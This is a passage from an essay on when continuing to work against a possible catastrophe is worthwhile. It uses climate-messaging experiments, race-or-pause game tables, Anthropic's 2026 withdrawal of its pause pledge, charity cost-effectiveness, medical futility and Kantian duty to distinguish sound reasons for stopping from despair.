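Experiments can separate cause from motive. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a passage from a literary text. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Finally, participants could do a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

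A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw it planted fewer trees, which took more effort than sharing, and it reduced support for climate policies among those who had doubted climate change beforehand.

None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting. About half of the comparison group completed all eight pages, which left limited room for improvement.

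Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the danger may have made planting a few trees feel futile. Another possible explanation is that the interventions that reduced planting were also the longest, so people had less time or patience left. Once the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other interventions increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Helplessness may therefore have reduced planting, but this experiment didn't isolate its effect. It also didn't test fatalism directly, because the message described how bad climate change would be, not whether anyone could stop it.

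An honest warning can include its condition, as the oracle's warning to Laius did. For example, someone could tell the neighbours that "the dam will burst unless six of us repair it tomorrow". But if the repair has only a 5% chance of holding, the neighbours need to know that too, because encouragement would then lead them to waste their work.

### "It will be built anyway"

Someone who is pessimistic about other people may also see that as a reason to add to a danger, for example by developing a dangerous technology when they have the chance.

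1. If we don't build it, somebody else will.
2. So the danger will be the same whether we build it or not.
3. If we build it, we will at least get the benefits.
4. Therefore we may as well build it.

The step from the first line to the second has the same gap as the Idle Argument. One company may be unable to stop a technology from being developed but still affect when it arrives, how many developers build it and how much care they take. Even a delay can be valuable because it gives people more time to prepare.

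In a simple example, two companies can each pause or race. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. They earn 10 points each if they both pause or both race. If only one races, it earns 20 and the other earns nothing. The table gives the risk of catastrophe and the average result for your company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 5% risk: 10 − 5 = 5 | 25% risk: 0 − 25 = −25 |
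| You race | 25% risk: 20 − 25 = −5 | 30% risk: 10 − 30 = −20 |

If a company expects its rival to pause, it does better by pausing too, because 5 is better than −5, but if it expects its rival to race, it loses less by racing. As with the dam, the outcome is therefore stable whether both companies pause or both race. Two companies that would both prefer a pause can end up racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

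The game changes if most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people and each company would lose only 20 points. Racing is then better for a company whatever its rival does. It earns 15 points instead of 9 if the rival pauses, and 4 instead of −5 if the rival races. Expecting the rival to pause no longer gives a company a reason to pause, and only a law or a penalty would make both do so.

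So when a rival is certain to race, the argument can be correct about a company's own interests, but it is still wrong about the danger, because joining the race raises the risk in the table from 25% to 30%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that increase means 50,000 additional deaths on average.

For someone who cares about everyone, the argument is sound only if joining would not raise the total risk. An engineer who turns down a job may know that an equally skilled and careful applicant will take it the next day, and a fiftieth company may hardly speed up the technology. But it is harder to believe that one of the few leading developers could join without adding risk, because its rivals watch what it does.

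The calculation also depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose your rival will race if you do, but has a chance *c* of pausing if you pause. Pausing is worth 5*c* − 25(1 − *c*), which is better than the −20 from racing when *c* is above about 17%. So a company that is 80% sure its rival would race regardless should still pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can argue that pausing alone would make things worse, which is a stronger claim than that its restraint would be useless. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it gave up a promise to pause.

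Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

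Anthropic (2026) reported that it had hoped clear warning levels would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

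Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

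*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument against pausing alone. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could be less safe. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

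The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

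That question concerns *c*, the chance that others would follow. Suppose Anthropic is right that a careful company makes a race safer, and that the risk is 25% if the company and its rival both race, 30% if it pauses alone, and 5% if both pause. Pausing then gives an average risk of (30 − 25*c*)%, which is below 25% when *c* is above 20%. So the company should pause if it has more than a one in five chance of getting its rival to pause too, even though pausing alone would increase the risk.

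Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that the same principles helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. So competitors do sometimes follow. But a company gives up far less by writing a policy than by stopping work on its main product, so their willingness to adopt policies is weak evidence that they would also stop work.

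Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous warning levels fits the experiments with unknown targets, where people promised a lot and then failed to deliver. A promise to stop at a line is hard to keep, and hard for others to rely on, if nobody can tell when the company has crossed it. The same experiments give reason to doubt nonbinding goals. Anthropic also makes money by continuing, so it has a motive to underestimate the chance that others would stop if it did.

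A board member described the old policy as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Being tied down is a disadvantage for a company if its rivals will race whatever it does, but it can help if they are undecided, because they have little reason to trust a promise that the company can easily withdraw. Withdrawing the promise may also have lowered *c*, since each rival now has more reason to expect the others to continue.

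The argument against pausing alone doesn't apply to a promise to pause only if the other leading developers do too. Like the neighbours' pledge, the promise would take effect only once enough others had signed, so no careful company would have to fall behind. The companies would still have to agree on which developers count and find a way to check that all of them had stopped.

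## When stopping, or switching to other work, is the better choice

Someone can stop working on a danger without believing that effort is pointless. They may think their work does some good but would do more elsewhere, or that it could make matters worse.

### What else the effort could achieve

Suppose 1,000 person-years of work would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people on Earth by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 800 per person-year. If a person-year spent elsewhere would save 20 lives, work on the catastrophe would save 40 times as many. Switching would be better only if the 1,000 person-years cut the risk by less than 0.00025 percentage points.

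The figure of 20 is invented, but a published estimate can replace it. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates that saving a life costs about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine and $5,500 through malaria nets. If a specialist's year of work costs $200,000, including an office and equipment, the same money spent on malaria medicine would save about 50 lives. To match that, the year of work on the catastrophe would have to cut the risk by at least 0.0006 points. The minimum would be 0.0005 points if the money went to malaria nets instead, and 0.0007 points if it went to vitamin A supplements.

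Those costs are averages, and extra money often buys less. In an example from GiveWell (2021), the first $1 million spent on nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves one life per $5,000, while the next $2 million saves one per $8,000. But the alternative can still use a lot of money. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces the largest such commitment the funder has made. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, so the same sum spent on preventing the catastrophe would have to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000 to do as much good.

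The guess about how much the work lowers the risk matters far more than the choice of charity.

| Cut in the risk from 1,000 person-years | Lives saved per person-year | Compared with 50 lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8,000 | 160 times as many |
| 0.01 points | 800 | 16 times as many |
| 0.001 points | 80 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.0001 points | 8 | about a sixth as many |
| 0.00001 points | 0.8 | about a sixtieth as many |

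Nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of something that has never happened, so two careful people could easily choose rows far apart. Being unsure which row is right is a reason to stay. For example, someone who is 99% sure of the 0.0001 figure but gives a 1% chance to 0.1 points should expect the work to save about 88 lives per person-year.

It may be easier to judge how sure you would have to be, before moving 1,000 person-years to other work, that no amount of effort is enough. The table shows this for the earlier model, in which a soluble problem needs anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years.

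| Work that others will do | The alternative saves 50 lives per person-year | The alternative saves 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 person-years | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 person-years | 99.4% | 94% |

The bottom right-hand figure is the strongest case for switching. It applies when the field is already crowded and the alternative is very good, for example work that would lower the risk of a pandemic killing 100 million people by half a percentage point for every 1,000 person-years. Someone in that position needs to be only 94% confident that the first danger is uncontrollable, and evidence can sometimes support that much confidence.

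The size of the loss matters as much. If the catastrophe would kill a million people instead of eight billion, 1,000 person-years of work would have to cut the risk by five percentage points to match malaria medicine. Few efforts could do that against a risk that is almost impossible to control, so people working on risks of this size will often do better to switch.

People can also switch because they doubt the danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for an existential risk from AI are weak, poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive causes. This is almost the opposite of leaving because the danger is too great, but it can justify the same decision, since a smaller risk leaves less to reduce. If the risk is 0.0001%, even eliminating it would lower it by only 0.0001 percentage points.

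The risk of catastrophe is a reason to stay rather than switch to other work, because it reduces the expected benefit of that work. Suppose a child saved from malaria could expect another 60 years of life, but there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe will kill everyone in ten years. Saving the child then adds 15 years of life on average, a quarter of the usual benefit.

### Work that raises the risk

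Switching to other work makes sense only if that work would do more good. If the current work makes the catastrophe more likely, doing nothing is better than continuing.

Imagine a plan to fire an untested device at an asteroid that may or may not hit Earth. It has a 1% chance of diverting an asteroid that would have hit, and a 20% chance of pushing one that would have missed onto a collision course. The net cut in the risk is

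(baseline risk × chance of preventing the impact) − (survival chance × chance of causing it)

| | Baseline risk 99% | Baseline risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | 0.99 points | 0.5 points |
| Risk added | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Net effect on the risk | 0.79 points lower | 9.5 points higher |

At a baseline risk of 99%, the plan is worth trying even though the device is 20 times as likely to ruin a good outcome as to rescue a bad one. People who say there is nothing left to lose therefore have a real argument, but it depends on the 99% estimate. Someone who is 90% sure of that estimate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 50%, should expect the plan to raise the risk by about 0.24 percentage points.

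A desperate person is likely to overestimate the baseline risk, which makes a plan's harm look small, and to overestimate the plan's chance of working by stacking assumptions. Even a plan that could never cause the catastrophe can do harm by taking resources from better work, as Yudkowsky warned.

### What doctors mean by futile

Doctors have argued for decades about when a treatment is too unlikely to work to be worth giving. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed calling a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. Jecker and Schneiderman repeated the proposal in *Medical Futility* (1993) and complained that doctors increasingly gave treatments with no realistic hope of success, partly because they can "never say never" and partly from a misplaced fear of lawsuits.

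A treatment that has failed 100 times in a row may still work in 1% or 2% of cases. If it worked in 3% of cases, the chance of 100 straight failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can rule out only success rates above roughly 3% at the 95% confidence level.

The rule also requires deciding how small a chance is too small. *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, a Japanese survey, found no agreement on this. The 235 doctors who named a threshold gave answers from 0 to 80%, and the 756 laypeople who named one gave answers from 0 to 95%. The median was 10% in both groups, and many other respondents named no threshold.

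Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, call such thresholds arbitrary and point out that a patient may reasonably want a treatment that is unlikely to work when the alternative is certain death. They also warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. When doctors judge a condition hopeless, they withdraw treatment, the patients die, and the higher death rate seems to confirm the judgment.

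Some thresholds for stopping are mistaken because they depend on how likely the bad outcome is, rather than on how much treatment would reduce that likelihood. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* describes doctors who judge futility by whether a patient's chance of dying reaches 90% or 95%. If a patient has a 95% chance of dying with a transfusion but would certainly die without one, the transfusion raises their chance of survival by five percentage points. There may still be a good reason to withhold the blood. If it would raise the survival chances of five other patients by 30 percentage points each, giving it to them would save 1.5 lives in expectation instead of 0.05. But that is rationing, and Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the real reason is that it costs too much.

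A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so we have no past cases to study and would get no second attempt. Nobody can run a controlled trial either, because there is only one Earth. People have survived some dangers so far, but their survival doesn't show which efforts helped.

Even if a record existed, 100 failures would be far too few to justify stopping. They could not rule out a 3% chance of success, which is worth 240 million lives when eight billion are at stake. In the opening example, where each person-year could save 20 lives elsewhere, a 1 in 400,000 chance of success was enough to justify 1,000 person-years of work. Ruling out a chance that small would take about 1.2 million failures.

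A claim that work on such a danger achieves too little has to be based on knowledge of how the danger works. Test records can help show whether parts of a plan work, since engineers can test a rocket many times and a city can rehearse an evacuation. If one essential part of a plan has failed in 100 fair trials, that is good evidence against the plan, but not against other ways of dealing with the danger.

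### Whether a slim chance cancels a duty

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. They usually take "can" to mean having the ability and the opportunity, however slim the chance of success, so the principle doesn't seem to remove a duty to prevent a catastrophe when prevention is possible but very unlikely.

*Non-ideal accessibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes a less demanding principle, that "ought" implies something like "would probably succeed by trying". The required chance of success depends on the stakes. Suppose you have a 40% chance of finishing a marathon tomorrow. In one case, colleagues will give $1,000 to charity if you finish. In another, a kidnapper will torture and kill your four closest friends if you don't. The paper suggests that the threshold might be 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, so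 you ought to run only in the second.

Applying the 20% threshold to a global catastrophe would be a mistake. If the threshold fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, 20% for four people would become 1 in 10 billion for eight billion people. In the opening example, one person-year of work has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is a thousand times that threshold. Working for a year is a much greater sacrifice than running for a day, but the slim chance of success still doesn't obviously cancel the duty.

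The German philosopher Immanuel Kant set a stricter standard in his 1793 essay *On the Common Saying*. He argued that each generation has a duty to help make later ones better, and that doubts drawn from history can't cancel this duty unless they become certain. He wrote that past failure was no reason to give up on balloon flight, and even less reason to give up a moral aim that nobody has shown to be impossible. But preventing malaria deaths is also possible, so someone with time for only one task can't use Kant's test to choose. *Duty, nature, right* makes the related criticism that Kant insists on the duty but doesn't conclusively answer how individuals might act on it.

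Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, consider a case where success is impossible. A repressive state will stone a woman to death in 12 hours, and nothing anyone does can save her. They argue that nobody can have a duty to save her, or even to try, because it is irrational to intend to give yourself a chance that you know you don't have. But people may still have a duty to protest and to lobby their governments, because doing so honours her worth as a person.

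Because this reason to act doesn't depend on results, it is the best reply to someone who would abandon a hopeless cause entirely, but it doesn't show that the cause deserves a whole career. Southwood and Wiens distinguish honouring a value from promoting it. In their example, someone who wants less animal suffering can respond just as well by ending the worst practices of factory farming as by devoting themselves to the unattainable goal of abolishing it. Similarly, someone who wants fewer people to die has reason to do whatever prevents the most deaths, which may mean switching to other work.

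### Living well in the time left

Some people who expect a catastrophe would prefer to spend the remaining years with their families. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar incentive in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their economic model, extinction risk makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it. Having children can partly or fully offset the effect of the risk of one's own death, but not the effect of a risk that would kill the children too.

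From a selfish point of view, stopping is clearly the better choice. In the opening example, one person-year of work lowers everybody's risk by 0.00001 percentage points, which adds about two minutes to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to live. Even work a thousand times as effective would add only a day and a half for each year spent on it. The person-year in the example also saves 800 other people in expectation, so nearly all of the reason to do it is moral.

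Most people think morality leaves them some room to live their own lives. Few would say that everyone must spend their career preventing malaria, although many people could save several lives a year by donating. People who could work on preventing a catastrophe should have the same freedom. A near deadline strengthens their claim to it, because they can't postpone time with an elderly parent or a young child until the danger has passed.

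The claim is weaker for someone with rare skills, and weaker still for someone who has accepted responsibility for other people's safety. The head of a civil protection agency who wants to spend the last year at home should resign so someone else can do the job.

### Delay, damage limitation and preparation

People who give up on preventing a catastrophe can still try to limit the harm. Lawford-Smith argues that moral philosophy should describe the next-best actions as well as the best one. For example, if countries ought to leave their oil in the ground but won't, they ought at least to turn it into plastics instead of burning it.

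Delaying a catastrophe is valuable even if the delay never leads to prevention. Suppose the catastrophe is certain, and the average person would live another 40 years without it. Postponing it by one day gives eight billion people a day each, or about 22 million years of life in total. That is equivalent to giving 550,000 people another 40 years each, and is about two thirds of what the 0.01-point cut achieves. If the baseline risk is 1%, a day's delay is worth only a hundredth as much, and the benefits of the dangerous activity might easily outweigh it.

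Delay can also create new chances. Southwood and Wiens describe *dynamic duties*, which require people to change their circumstances so that an unattainable goal becomes attainable later. A treaty that is impossible this year may be possible after an election, if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then.

Limiting the damage becomes more valuable as the catastrophe becomes more likely. A plan that would save one person in a thousand if the catastrophe happened would save an expected 800,000 lives at a baseline risk of 10%, and 7.9 million at 99%. Prevention often loses value over the same range, as it does on the logistic curve. But damage limitation is impossible if nobody could survive the catastrophe.

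Protection can also make people careless. At a baseline risk of 50%, the same plan saves four million lives. But good shelters could make leaders more willing to go to war, and if that raised the risk by just over 0.05 points, it would cancel the benefit.

Preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe helps those who survive its immediate effects. Suppose a nuclear war would leave 800 million people alive, and a quarter of them would starve the following winter. Stockpiles that fed one in a hundred of those who would otherwise starve would save two million lives. Even if the war never came, the food would be useful after a volcanic eruption that ruined the world's harvests.

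### Telling good reasons from despair

People also stop because they are exhausted or disgusted, and then look for an argument to justify stopping. Yuen (2024), in *Kant on Hope's Value and Misanthropy*, finds Kant describing this process. People who accept a duty to future generations, and keep seeing others violate it, are likely to come to hate humanity and withdraw from society unless they can hope for progress. They may conclude that the danger is uncontrollable without having learned anything new about it. The hope Yuen describes requires only believing that success is possible, so people can keep it without exaggerating their chances.

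Someone who leaves because other work would be more valuable can name that work and intends to do it. Someone with no other work in mind has a different reason for leaving. They may need a rest, which is a good reason to stop for a while but isn't evidence about the danger. They should tell colleagues that they need a rest, because saying the problem is hopeless could persuade others to leave and cause the failure they predict.

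People who stop or switch to other work should also be able to say how much the work would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, and why they believe it would reduce it by less. Their explanation has to be specific to this danger. If it would apply equally well to every problem, it is probably a version of the Idle Argument. They have stopped too soon if they have considered only prevention, and not delay, protection or recovery.

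Another test for people thinking of leaving the work is whether they would advise a rested newcomer with the same skills against it. If not, the reason to leave lies in their own situation. They should also know what evidence would bring them back. Someone who takes every failure as proof that the danger is uncontrollable, and dismisses every success as too little and too late, has made up their mind for reasons other than the evidence.

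People can also deceive themselves into carrying on. In the Japanese survey, 88% of the doctors had given treatment they considered futile, often because patients or their families asked for it. A researcher whose reputation and salary depend on a project also has reasons not to notice that it is failing. A team can guard against both mistakes by agreeing, before it starts, which results would lead it to stop and by what date.
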